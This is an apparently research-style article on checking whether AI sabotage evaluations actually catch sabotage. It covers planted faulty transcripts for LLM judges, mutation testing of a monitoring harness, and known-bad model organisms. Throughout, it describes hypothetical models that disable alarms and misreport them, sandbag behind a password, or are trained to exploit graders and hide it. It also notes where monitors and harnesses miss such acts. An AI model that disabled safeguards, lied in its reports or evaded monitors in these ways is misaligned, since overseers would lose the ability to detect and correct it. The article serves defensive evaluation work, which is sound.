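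A sabotage evaluation should therefore plant false claims, worded in several ways, in the final reply. A model that had disabled an alarm might well write "all alarms are active", and a judge that has just checked five steps may not compare that sentence with the list. A separate call that checks each claim in the reply against the tool results seems worth trying, though Mohammadi did not test one. Taking a majority vote of three runs of the step judge tripled the cost and didn't help. Of the 42 promises the vote missed, 32 were not flagged in any of the three runs.

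A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts, including every clean one. Its sensitivity was 99% and its Δ was −0.01. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was still high at 0.85 because three quarters of the transcripts were faulty. Yet it named the right step in 222 of its 297 correct detections, so its answers depended partly on the transcripts' content. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, and a better one might have made it usable.

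### When faults are rare

Three quarters of Mohammadi's transcripts were faulty, and in real use the share would be far lower. This changes the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. If s is the judge's sensitivity, f its false-alarm rate and π the share of transcripts that are faulty, then

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Mohammadi calculated precision, the share of flags that are correct, for a fault rate of 5%. In 1,000 transcripts, 50 would be faulty and 950 clean. The reply judge, with a sensitivity of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, would raise about 31 correct flags and 314 false ones, a precision of 9%. The step judge had no false alarms, so its precision would be 100%. But it was tested on 100 clean runs, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, it would raise about 34 false flags and 43 correct ones, a precision of about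 55%. The strongest judge in Ghafouri's clinical study had a precision of 63% at a fault rate of 5% and 25% at a fault rate of 1%.

It therefore helps to include many more clean transcripts than the pairs require. They take little work to add, because a clean run needs no editing. Without them, the testers can't tell the people reading the flagged transcripts whether to expect a few false alarms or several hundred.

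### Judging clinical agents

Ghafouri applied the paired design to MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for agents working with patient records, and added 15 medication tasks. The 416 faulty copies covered eight kinds of fault: the wrong patient, a tenfold dose error, a swapped unit, an ignored test result, a skipped laboratory check, a misreported value, an order the agent reported but never placed, and a wrong clinical code. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged every transcript in several views.

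These are the average results when the judges' instructions were to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Clean transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

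When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the clean transcripts and detected nothing. Adding the tool calls helped, but false alarms stayed high until the judges could also see what the record system had returned. This makes sense because a judge needs those responses to check a reported value. If a harness saves an agent's commands but not their results, its judge has only the information available in the second row.

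Showing the scorer the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. This fits the Claude Mythos 5 incident, in which the model's reasoning led monitors to excuse a malicious upload. But Ghafouri planted clinical mistakes, and an agent planning sabotage might reveal its plan in its reasoning. It makes sense to test the scorer on the same planted set with and without the reasoning, to see which works better for the behavior in question.

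Misreported values were the hardest fault to detect even with the full transcript, with a Δ of 0.45. Ghafouri examined 40 explanations from judges that had called a transcript safe. In nine of them, the judge wrote that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the transcript anyway. Clearer instructions to flag such contradictions might fix this without a better model.

Specialist training did not guarantee a better judge. MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted for medicine, had a lower Δ than the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size (0.73 against 0.81). It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge caught all nine. Combining all six judges raised Δ only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge, because they tended to miss the same faults.

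The benchmark's own grader, which applies fixed rules and reference answers, caught every planted fault of seven types but passed all 38 transcripts with a skipped laboratory check. It missed these because it examines the orders that an agent submits, and a correct order looks the same whether or not the agent checked the laboratory result first. The grader's overall detection rate was 91%, which would have hidden this failure if reported alone. Among 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted, Ghafouri's stricter rules also found nine in which the agent had decided that no order was necessary without looking up the result that would justify this.

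Those stricter rules caught all 38 skipped checks, as expected, since they require the check. They caught none of the wrong clinical codes, while a majority vote of the judges caught all of them. Flagging a transcript when it failed either the rules or the majority vote caught 97% of all faults, compared with 71% for the rules alone and 87% for the judges alone.

Omissions need their own planted cases. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes, using a paired score on which guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a note contained added or altered information, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. Even the best design scored 0.53 when the testers removed one of two statements of the same fact. Ghafouri's judges did much better with skipped laboratory checks, catching 95% of them, perhaps because the required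 checks are known in advance, whereas a clinical note has no fixed list of contents.

Sabotage can also be an omission. For example, the ticket might tell the model to pause the alarms during a restart, and the model might never turn them back on. The judge's instructions could list the steps that every maintenance job must include, and the planted set should contain copies of transcripts with one of those steps missing.

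### Hand-labeled transcripts

Paired copies need an environment that can replay the edited steps, and they contain only faults that somebody thought of. If the behavior already turns up in real transcripts, labeling some of those by hand is a better way to start. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this for scanners, its term for any automated method of finding patterns in transcripts. The testers run the scanner and draw a sample that covers every category it can assign, including borderline cases and transcripts it didn't flag. People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's verdicts, and the testers compare those labels with the verdicts. One careful person is enough to label something objective, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but a subjective matter such as harmfulness needs several people.

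A scanner for refusals in hacking exercises illustrates this. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" had missed models that refused in other words, so its developers wrote instructions for a language model and checked it on 400 samples. The model's F1 score for detecting whether a refusal had occurred was 0.998. When they reviewed the results, though, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the task was impossible. The definition of a refusal hadn't mentioned this, so they extended it. A near-perfect score on a validation set only means that the scanner agrees with the labels, which can miss the same cases.

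Hand labels work badly when the behavior is very rare. Suppose the monitoring judge has missed 5 acts of sabotage among the 500 transcripts. A random sample of 50 transcripts has a 59% chance of containing none of them. Dubois and colleagues recommend synthetic cases in this situation, and they advise rechecking the whole setup whenever the model behind the scanner changes. Updates to the serving software may also warrant a recheck, because a newer version changed 111 of the 400 verdicts from Mohammadi's reply judge while the model stayed the same.

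A validation set also needs enough positive cases. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, part of the documentation for the transcript-analysis tool Inspect Scout, describes a validation set as a list of transcript identifiers, each with the result the scanner should return. For scanners that can return several labeled findings, the software treats a missing label as a negative, so a case whose expected answer is "no deception" passes if the scanner returns nothing. A scanner that never returned a finding would therefore score 95% accuracy on a set that was 95% negative.

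### Automatic edits and better rubrics

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that writes the edits automatically. For single answers, it rewrites a response so that the correct verdict flips, and it makes other versions that differ in spacing, wording or length but should keep the same score. It also sends the judge identical copies to check whether it gives them the same score. For agents, one model reads a transcript and plans a sequence of edits, a second rewrites the agent's messages, and a third can check whether the result breaks the rule in question.

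The tool suits a team that wants a broad first check of a judge, particularly one that scores single answers. Using it on agent transcripts requires much more supervision. When Dev and colleagues used it to plant violations in 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, human reviewers had to correct 14 of them. They mainly blame the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that wrote the edits, and such training is an obstacle for anyone planting sabotage this way. On the corrected set, three of the four judges each missed 2 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 transcripts that the tool had edited to be acceptable, while the other judges each wrongly flagged 1. These numbers are too small to rank the judges, but they show that a judge needs testing for both missed violations and false alarms.

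Layout changes seemed to affect the judges' verdicts more than wording changes did. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the judges gave the expected verdict for 50% to 62% of responses with altered spacing and for 72% of paraphrases. But they gave it for only 68% of exact duplicates, so part of the layout effect may be ordinary inconsistency. A team should measure how often a judge's verdict changes on identical text before attributing a change to a harmless edit.

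A fixed list of edits also won't suit every judge. Ludwick and Hsiao ran the Judge Reliability Harness, without its optional human review, on five judges that each scored a different quality. Of 35 combinations of edit and judge, 21 (60%) yielded a valid family of tests, and none of these exposed a fault in the judges of toxicity or professionalism. Their own system, which designs edits for each judge, had a similar success rate (58%), but it started from 133 combinations and found faults in all five judges. They were comparing their own tool with a rival, on summaries of news and meetings, so the size of its advantage may not carry over to sabotage. Designing edits around what the judge is supposed to detect is probably still good advice there.

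Once planted faults have exposed a weakness, testers can use them to repair the judge's rubric, the list of criteria it scores against. *MUBRIC* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model compared 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers, described what was wrong with the worse ones, and turned the recurring defects into 201 reusable instructions for damaging a good answer. For each new task, the Mubric system writes a rubric and a reference answer, plants suitable defects in copies of the answer, and checks that each defect makes the answer worse. If a defect barely lowers the score, the system revises the rubric and tests it on the same copies, keeping the revision only if it penalizes the defects more.

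In one example, the task was a recipe for tahini, a sesame paste. The planted defect was a false statement that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil. The original and the faulty version both scored 100 out of 100 on the first rubric, which covered ingredients and preparation steps. After Mubric added a criterion about factual accuracy, the faulty version's score dropped to 87.5.

Across 703 tasks, Mubric's rubrics picked the better of two answers 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best existing method. The planted defects seem to account for part of this gain. In a smaller comparison with one model, the original rubrics scored 47.9%, rubrics the model revised without seeing any defects scored 45.4%, and Mubric's scored 51.8%. Using defects invented for each task, instead of ones drawn from real answers, lowered the score to 44.2%. These are modest gains on a hard test.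 Yang and colleagues also left out safety tasks, because the right verdict may depend on a policy that the task doesn't mention. Anyone using the method to test sabotage evaluations would have to write that policy into the task first.

Mubric's approach suits a team that already has a set of planted faults and knows which ones its judge misses. Suppose the monitoring judge gives a 3 to a transcript in which the model raises an alarm's threshold so high that the alarm can't go off. The team can add a criterion about any change that stops an alarm from going off. The judge will probably catch that transcript next time, but this is weak evidence that it has improved, because the team wrote the criterion with that transcript in mind. The team should leave some of the planted faults out of the revision and use them to test the new rubric.

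## Changing the harness code to see whether the controls notice

Planted transcripts can test the rest of the harness as well as the judge, but a harness could pass every one of them and still lose evidence in a way that none of them tests. Mutation testing looks for such gaps by treating the planted transcripts as the tests and the harness code as the program under test. Testers make a mutant, which is a copy of the harness with one deliberate fault, and run the controls on it. If the controls still pass, the testers have found a way for the harness to break that those controls would miss.

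*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a harness with several such gaps. The harness measures how much an AI agent adds to a bank's existing checks on its credit models. An early version passed all 15 of its own checks, a later one all 41, and another all 62, yet reviews found nine defects in them. One defect was that the code meant to compare a program with a reference never ran the program, so every comparison passed. Another left missing and invalid answers out of the miss rate. Ahmadi Achachlouei then rebuilt the nine defects as 16 mutants, three of which survived until the suite gained new checks aimed at them.

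### Ten faults in the monitoring harness

A mutation operator is a rule for making a faulty copy of the code, called a mutant, such as "delete a line" or "replace *at least* with *above*". General-purpose tools apply simple operators like these throughout a program. For a harness, it makes sense to add operators that imitate known ways of losing evidence. A control kills a mutant if it passes on the original harness and fails on the mutant, and a mutant survives if no control kills it.

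Suppose the monitoring harness has six controls, all of them finished transcripts that enter just before scoring. Three contain sabotage that is visible only in the tool calls, and the judge gives each of these a 9 or a 10. The other three are their clean parents, which get a 1 or a 2. All six are short. They get new random names for each run, and the report must list exactly the three faulty ones as flagged. The testers make ten mutants:

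| Change to the harness | What the report shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves tool calls out of the judge's input | 0 of 6 flagged | Killed |
| Reads the score from a missing field, with 1 as the default | 0 of 6 flagged | Killed |
| Discards flagged episodes as invalid | 0 of 3 flagged | Killed |
| Reads the results file from an earlier run | 3 of 6 flagged, with old names | Killed |
| Overwrites earlier episodes with later ones | Only the last episode | Killed |
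| Inverts the comparison, so that scores below 7 count as flags | 3 of 6 flagged, the wrong three | Killed |
| Changes "at least 7" to "above 7" | The correct three | Survives |
| Keeps only the last 50,000 characters of a transcript | The correct three | Survives |
| Records a 1 when the judge returns an error | The correct three | Survives |
| Changes "at least 7" to "above 6" | The correct three | Equivalent |

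The last mutant is equivalent because the judge gives only whole numbers, so "at least 7" and "above 6" select the same scores. No control could ever tell the two programs apart, and it would be unfair to count this one against the controls. If the controls kill K of M mutants and E are equivalent, the mutation score is

K/(M − E) = 6/(10 − 1) = 6/9 = 0.67.

The list of survivors is more useful than the score because each survivor is a possible explanation for the original result of 0 of 500. For instance, a harness that cut long transcripts would still pass all six controls.

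The score also depends on what the testers compare. Suppose they had checked only that the report flags three of the six transcripts, not which three. The results file from an earlier control run would pass, and so would the inverted comparison, which flags the three clean transcripts instead of the three faulty ones. The same six transcripts would then kill four mutants, for a score of 4/9, or 0.44.

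### Why a control misses a fault

A control detects a fault only if three things happen. The control must make the faulty code run (reachability). The fault must then change the program's state, such as its stored scores and flags (infection). That change must carry through the later steps to the output (propagation).

Two of the survivors fail on reachability. None of the controls is long enough for the harness to cut anything, and none makes the judge return an error, so the faulty code never runs. The change to "above 7" fails on infection. That line runs for every transcript, but a score of 9 is both at least 7 and above 7, so the flag comes out the same. The inverted comparison would fail on propagation if the report gave only a count, because all six flags would be wrong but the count would still be three.

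Running a line of code is therefore much easier than testing it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task in which GPT-5.4 had to write tests for a function that processes incoming mail. The benchmark then replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they used messages that the program had already seen, for which 0 is the correct result. More generally, agents wrote tests for what a function should do but rarely for what it should leave alone. Someone who asks a model to write the controls for a harness should expect the same gap.

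In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared how much code the tests run with how many mutants they kill in ten widely used agent systems. They looked at code that depends on a language model's output, which resembles the harness code that reads a judge's reply. The systems' own tests killed 33.6% of the mutants on average, and the lowest score was 3.6%. Kimi Code had the highest score, 70.9%, although its tests ran 92.8% of the relevant lines. These scores count equivalent mutants as misses, so the true figures are probably a little higher.

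Testers can choose where to look for a difference. Weak mutation compares the original and the mutant just after the changed code runs, so it requires only reachability and infection. Strong mutation compares the final outputs and requires all three conditions. Weak mutation takes less computation because the rest of the program doesn't have to run, but strong mutation is the right standard for the controls because people act on a harness's report. Weak mutation is still useful for diagnosis. If a control changes the list of flags but not the report, a later step is removing the difference.

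### Three controls for the three survivors

The conditions also indicate what each new control needs:

- For "above 7", the control must produce a score of exactly 7. A real judge might give the same transcript a 7 today and an 8 next month, so it is better to replace the judge with a small program that always returns 7. The original harness flags the transcript and the mutant doesn't. A companion control that returns 6 must not be flagged by either threshold, and it would catch a change in the other direction.
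- For truncation, the control is a transcript of perhaps 60,000 characters in which the model disables an alarm at the very start. The mutant cuts the sabotage out. A second copy with the sabotage at the end would catch a harness that keeps the beginning instead.
- For judge errors, the stand-in for the judge returns an error. The original harness reports one unscored episode, while the mutant reports a clean one.

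The controls now kill all nine non-equivalent mutants. This doesn't mean they would catch most faults, because the testers wrote them with these mutants in mind. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, has the same problem on a larger scale. Its grading tests reject 550 of 567 non-equivalent mutants (97.0%), but its developers had used those mutants to find and fix weak tests, and they call the figure an upper bound on the detection rate for new bugs. Ahmadi Achachlouei likewise treats the 16 mutants as a guard against the return of old defects, not as a measure of how many new ones the suite would detect. Testers would get a fairer estimate from new mutants that nobody had seen while writing the controls.

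### Deciding which mutants are equivalent

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent to the original program, so somebody usually has to examine the surviving mutants.

A practical way to settle a case is to look for an input that makes the mutant's output differ from the original's. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026), which tests AI-written plans for checking chip designs, counts a mutant only if a legal input exposes the fault and a formal proof confirms that the mutated design differs from the original. Such a proof usually isn't feasible for a harness, but an input that exposes the fault is enough, and that input is often the missing control.

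Whether two versions are equivalent can also depend on assumptions about the input. "Above 6" and "at least 7" agree only while every score is a whole number. If the team later averages two judges' scores, a transcript with a 6 and a 7 gets 6.5, which is above 6 but not at least 7.

Leaving out too many mutants makes weak controls look strong. *muteval*, an open-source tool, applies mutation testing to the instructions, documents and tools of a system built on a language model, then reruns the developer's existing tests. In its published example, the tests kill 7 of 21 mutants, a score of 33%. Another 11 mutants didn't change the system's output on any test case, and excluding them gives an "effective" score of 7 of 10, or 70%. The tool sensibly reports both scores, because a mutant that doesn't change the output on these test cases may change it on others. In the monitoring example, all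 three survivors leave the report on the six controls unchanged. Excluding them would give a score of 6/6 and hide every gap the exercise found.

Surviving mutants are worth sorting by where they occur in the code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built programs for checking other programs' answers, with formal proofs that the checkers were correct. Of 96 mutants that survived the proofs, 10 were equivalent to the original code and 32 only made a checker reject more than it had to. Five were in the code that outputs the verdict, which the developers had assumed was correct. They then extended the proofs to cover it. Developers can easily make the same assumption about the last few lines of a harness, which turn a list of flags into a sentence in a report.

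### Keeping the cost down

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) reports that equivalent mutants have not been the main obstacle to mutation testing in industry. The amount of computation required and the difficulty of fitting the method into programmers' work are also serious problems. Every mutant needs its own run of the tests, which was infeasible for Google's two billion lines of code, according to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021). Google therefore mutates only the lines a programmer has just changed and shows the surviving mutants during code review. Feedback from more than 20,000 developers also helped it suppress uninformative mutants, which raised the share of useful ones from 15% to 89%.

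An evaluation harness is tiny by comparison, but calls to a judge cost money. Suppose the testers run each of the six original controls three times on the original harness and three times on each of ten mutants. That is 6 × 3 × 11 = 198 calls. Nine of the ten mutants don't change what the judge receives, so the testers can reuse the replies saved from the original harness. Only the mutant that leaves out the tool calls needs new replies, which reduces the total to 36 calls.

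Saved replies also prevent false kills. If a judge changes its verdict on identical text 5% of the time, independently for each transcript, then the verdict on at least one of six controls will change in 26% of runs (1 − 0.95⁶). The testers might mistake this random variation for the controls catching a fault. If new replies are unavoidable, taking the majority of three verdicts for each control lowers this chance to about 4%.

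### Small faults and larger ones

Real bugs can be larger than a changed comparison, and several can occur together. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward defended the use of small, single faults with two assumptions. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so their mistakes resemble small changes to a correct program. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch most of the complicated faults built from them. Researchers have tested these assumptions by comparing mutants with real bugs.

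Coupling holds for some combinations of faults in the monitoring harness. Suppose one fault makes the judge return an error on a long transcript, and another records that error as a score of 1. The long control catches this, although the testers wrote it to detect truncation. But faults can mask each other. If a change to the judge's instructions reverses the scale, so that 1 means clear sabotage, and another change inverts the comparison, the six original controls pass, even though either fault alone would make them fail. The new control with a fixed score of 7 would catch the pair, because the inverted comparison would not flag that score.

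The competent-programmer hypothesis describes honest mistakes, not code that a model writes to hide evidence. All ten mutants treat planted and real transcripts alike, so a high mutation score is very weak evidence that the controls would catch sabotage of the harness.

### Mutating instructions and permissions

Some important faults are in text or settings instead of code, so deleting one line of the judge's instructions is a mutation too. If the monitoring judge has an instruction to flag any threshold set too high for an alarm to go off, and all the controls still pass after it is deleted, then probably either no control contains a raised threshold or the judge catches such cases without the instruction. Planting one raised threshold would show which explanation is right. *AgentAssay* (2026) formalizes this approach for AI agents, with separate operators for prompts, tools, models and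 context.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies the approach to systems in which several agents divide up the work. In one example, an airline's customer service system, a first agent passes each request to either an agent that answers common questions or an agent that books seats. The settings forbid the question-answering agent to change a seat. Removing that restriction doesn't affect a customer who asks about baggage, so an ordinary test is unlikely to reveal that it is missing.

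The researchers wrote 14 operators that change which agents can pass work to each other, or change an agent's allowed tools, forbidden tools or instructions. Applying these to ten workflows produced 1,873 mutants. To limit the cost, the researchers capped the number of mutants per operator in each workflow, which left 1,084 to run. Each test ran three times with a majority vote, and the study took 29,601 agent runs with GPT-4.1 mini. A mutant counted as killed if it differed from the original in which agents and tools took part, differed in the result or order of the steps, or made a tool call that the original forbade.

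The table gives the share of detectable mutants that each set of tests killed.

| Tests | Agents and tools differ | Result or steps differ | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks near the entry point, as a developer might write | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Basic tasks for each agent | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| A random tenth of all the tests | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| One test for every agent, connection, permission and restriction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

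The scores in the last row are perfect by definition, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as detectable only if this full set of tests could detect it. The three smaller sets are simple approximations of how people test, not tests that developers wrote. The useful result is how many mutants the smaller sets miss, and which kinds of faults those are.

Removed restrictions were the hardest to detect. When detection was judged by the result or order of steps, the smaller sets caught only 19% to 28% of them. In this setup, deleting a restriction does not by itself let the agent use the tool, because the agent also needs a positive permission, so these figures don't measure how often forbidden actions were missed. The last column is a better guide to danger because it covers 177 mutants in which a forbidden call succeeded. The smaller sets caught between 40% and 56% of those.

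Both results occur because agents seldom try something forbidden unless a test pushes them to. The full set includes a request aimed at each restriction, such as asking the question-answering agent to change a seat. A harness that is supposed to block or record certain actions needs controls that attempt those actions. For example, if the monitoring harness should raise a flag whenever the model edits the alarm log, a scripted model has to edit the log, because five hundred episodes of routine maintenance might never include such an edit.

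### Language models that write mutants

Simple operators produce many mutants that any test would kill, and few that expose a specific weakness. A language model can do better if it is given the tests. Kiele and colleagues gave five models short programming problems with correct solutions and asked them to introduce a subtle bug that the existing tests would miss. A much larger hidden set of tests then checked whether each mutant was a real fault.

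When the models saw the existing tests, 87.7% of their mutants on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, passed those tests and failed a hidden one. The share was 12.2% when the models didn't see the tests, and 4.4% for a rule-based tool. On a second benchmark, the shares were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%. These were single functions with only a few tests each, so it would probably be harder to get a fault past the controls in a harness spread across many files. Still, it would take little effort to give a model the harness code and the controls and ask it for a fault that gets past them.

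Meta has used targeted mutants in production software. Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH, which started in this case from privacy bugs that engineers had already found. It works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites part of a program to include a bug similar to a known one.
2. The system keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, so every mutant it keeps is a survivor.
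3. A second prompt asks the model whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. A third prompt asks for a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant, and the system runs the test to confirm that it does.

ACH made 31,677 mutants from 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android apps and other products. Of these mutants, 9,095 built and passed the existing tests. About a quarter of those were identical or nearly identical to the original text, and the model classified 4,660 as genuinely different. They led to 571 new tests. Of these tests, 277 ran no new lines and only checked old ones more strictly, so line coverage would have been a poor way to select them.

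Judging equivalence was the weak step at first. The model found only 47% of the equivalent mutants, and 79% of those it called equivalent really were. Simple preprocessing of the code raised these figures to 96% and 95%. Mistakes in this step do limited harm because no test can fail on an equivalent mutant, so the system proposes none. When engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed ACH's tests, they accepted 73% but considered only 36% relevant to privacy. The bugs the model planted often did not match the concern it had been given, though many of the resulting tests were useful for other reasons.

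An evaluation team could use the same four steps. In the first prompt, they would describe an earlier case in which a flagged episode failed to reach the report, instead of a privacy bug, and ask for a similar fault elsewhere in the harness. Someone would then have to check whether the new controls are relevant, because many of ACH's tests were about something else.

Timing also matters, because a harness that passed in March may have new code by May. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a later system that writes tests for risky code changes just before they go live. It has stopped severe bugs, and automatic filters reduced human review by 70%. The natural time to test a harness is whenever somebody merges a change, particularly one that a model wrote.

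### Finding what a benchmark leaves unchecked

Mutation can also help an auditor decide where to look in a finished evaluation. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks that count a programming task as solved when the model's code passes a fixed set of tests. Their system, TestJack, examines each passing solution and looks for a task requirement that the tests didn't check.

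An AI agent first sets up three copies of the project, one with the model's solution, one with the reference solution and one with no solution. An official test that passes on the unsolved copy is not evidence of success, just as a do-nothing run that passes is a sign of a faulty scorer. The agent lists the task's requirements and, where time allows, makes mutants of the model's solution and runs the official tests on them. If a mutant survives, those tests don't constrain the behavior it changed, so the agent looks for faults there first. When the agent suspects a fault, it writes a new test that must pass on the reference solution and fail on the model's. A second agent rejects any test that checks for something the task didn't require.

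Such a search can find faults like the one in a GPT-5.6 solution to a task about a library catalogue. The code had to move readers' notes from one record to another and count the notes it couldn't move, but it always reported one failure, however many there were. The official test included exactly one immovable note, so it could not distinguish a correct count from a constant. Adding a second such note would expose the fault.

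TestJack found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 solutions that had passed (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. These figures depend on how AI agents interpreted each task's requirements, and some instructions were ambiguous. Yao and colleagues didn't measure how much the mutants contributed, so the result supports the audit as a whole and not mutation in particular.

The paper compares TestJack with SWE-ABS, an older method that strengthens a benchmark's tests before anyone has seen a model's solutions, partly by making sure the tests reject mutants of the reference solution. On three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the faulty solutions that the full audit had identified. A smaller-scale version of TestJack, which examined a few real solutions per task and reused the resulting tests on the others, caught 72.4%. Neither method is precise, since the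 full audit had also rejected only about half of the solutions that each one rejected. But the large difference in what they caught favors basing some of the controls on what models actually do. For the monitoring service, that could mean reading a few dozen of the 500 transcripts, looking for unusual ways the model uses its tools, and planting sabotage that takes the same form.

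## Running known-bad models through the whole pipeline

The controls described so far supply the bad act, either as text in a transcript or as a script that switches off an alarm, so they can't show whether a model inclined toward sabotage would commit any in these scenarios. A known-bad model, prompted or trained to show a chosen bad behavior, can test this because nobody scripts its individual actions. It also goes through the harness as an ordinary model does, from the first instruction to the final report.

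Suppose the testers instruct a model to weaken alarms whenever it can do so unnoticed, and they run it through the 500 monitoring episodes. They compare the alarm settings before and after each episode and find that the model weakened an alarm in 200 of them. The judge flags 150 of those, and 120 appear in the report. The scenarios drew out the behavior 40% of the time, the judge caught 75% of the cases, and the later steps kept 80% of the flags:

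0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.24.

Planted transcripts could have revealed the cases lost at the judge and in later stages, but not the 60% of episodes in which a model disposed to sabotage did nothing. If the model had weakened an alarm in only 3 episodes, the scenarios would be the main problem, and a better judge would hardly help.

UK AISI's sabotage evaluation shows how hard it is to work without a known-bad model. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, so they had no real cases to tune their grader on. The grader flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers checked a subset and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The researchers therefore relied on human review for their sabotage results, but that review couldn't show how much real sabotage the grader would catch.

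### Prompted and fine-tuned models

The easiest known-bad model to make is an ordinary model with an extra instruction in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. This takes minutes and works with any model that accepts a system prompt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same multiple-choice questions about misaligned behavior under two different prompts. The model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when the prompt told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose. This is good evidence that the answer key is not reversed, but it is an easy control to pass because the second prompt makes it nearly explicit which answers count as misaligned.

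When a prompt plants the bad behavior, the harness has to hide the instruction from the judge, which could otherwise flag the instruction instead of the behavior. The instruction also has to reach the model. In Souly and colleagues' setup, a second model writes the system prompt of the model under test, and a harness like that could overwrite the planted instruction and run an ordinary model without anyone noticing. Searching for the instruction in the text the model received would reveal this. The model may also refuse to follow the instruction, or quote it in its reasoning and make the behavior too easy for the judge to detect.

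Fine-tuning trains the behavior into the model, so there is no instruction to hide or overwrite, but it takes much more work. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, needed three rounds of training to recreate the grader-exploiting model from Anthropic's auditing game. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing the graders' flaws, then on pairs of answers in which one exploited the flaws more than the other, and then on conversations that taught it not to confess. A simpler method, training the model to imitate answers that exploited many flaws, generalized less well to flaws left out of the training.

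A fine-tuned model is closer than a prompted one to what evaluators worry about, because it misbehaves without being told to in the conversation. But training can damage a model's other abilities, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism*. A prompted model is probably enough for a team that wants to check its harness after every code change. A fine-tuned one makes more sense for an occasional test of a full audit, particularly if the investigators can read the system prompt.

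### Checking that the model misbehaves

When an evaluation finds no misbehavior in a known-bad model, as with any other model, either the model behaved well or the harness missed what it did. Testers therefore need evidence from outside the harness that the model misbehaved. In the monitoring example, they can compare the alarm settings before and after each episode, which doesn't involve the judge.

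Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set explicit entry rules for the known-bad models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Their models performed badly unless the input contained a password, which couldn't hint at how to solve the task. To show that it still had the ability it was hiding, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions.

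A known-bad model that should respond to a trigger also needs a test without the trigger. Wang and colleagues measure the behavior on inputs that differ only in whether the trigger is present. In the monitoring example, if a model switches off alarms whether or not the log file contains the note about its earlier mistake, its behavior can't show that the note is what triggers it.

Many known-bad models misbehave only some of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a short check of three published ones, which gave misaligned answers 6.7%, 17.5% and 29.2% of the time. At 6.7%, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is 25% in 20 episodes and about 3% in 50. Before scoring anything else in the study, the judge scored two reference answers for alignment and gave them 0 and 95, as it should have. It also scored 400 answers from the model before any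 fine-tuning and found none misaligned.

Every known-bad model needs a benign model as a negative control, and the two should get comparable treatment. If only the saboteur has an unusual prompt or extra training, the harness may be detecting that difference rather than the sabotage. For example, a prompted saboteur could be paired with a model whose prompt tells it to tidy the comments in every configuration file it opens.

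Benign models also need to meet criteria for inclusion. Taylor and colleagues required theirs to score no more than five points below the models they were trained from, because a larger drop might mean that training had accidentally taught them to underperform. Two of the benign models lost around ten points on hacking exercises, so the organizers excluded that task for those two.

### Ten prompted quirks

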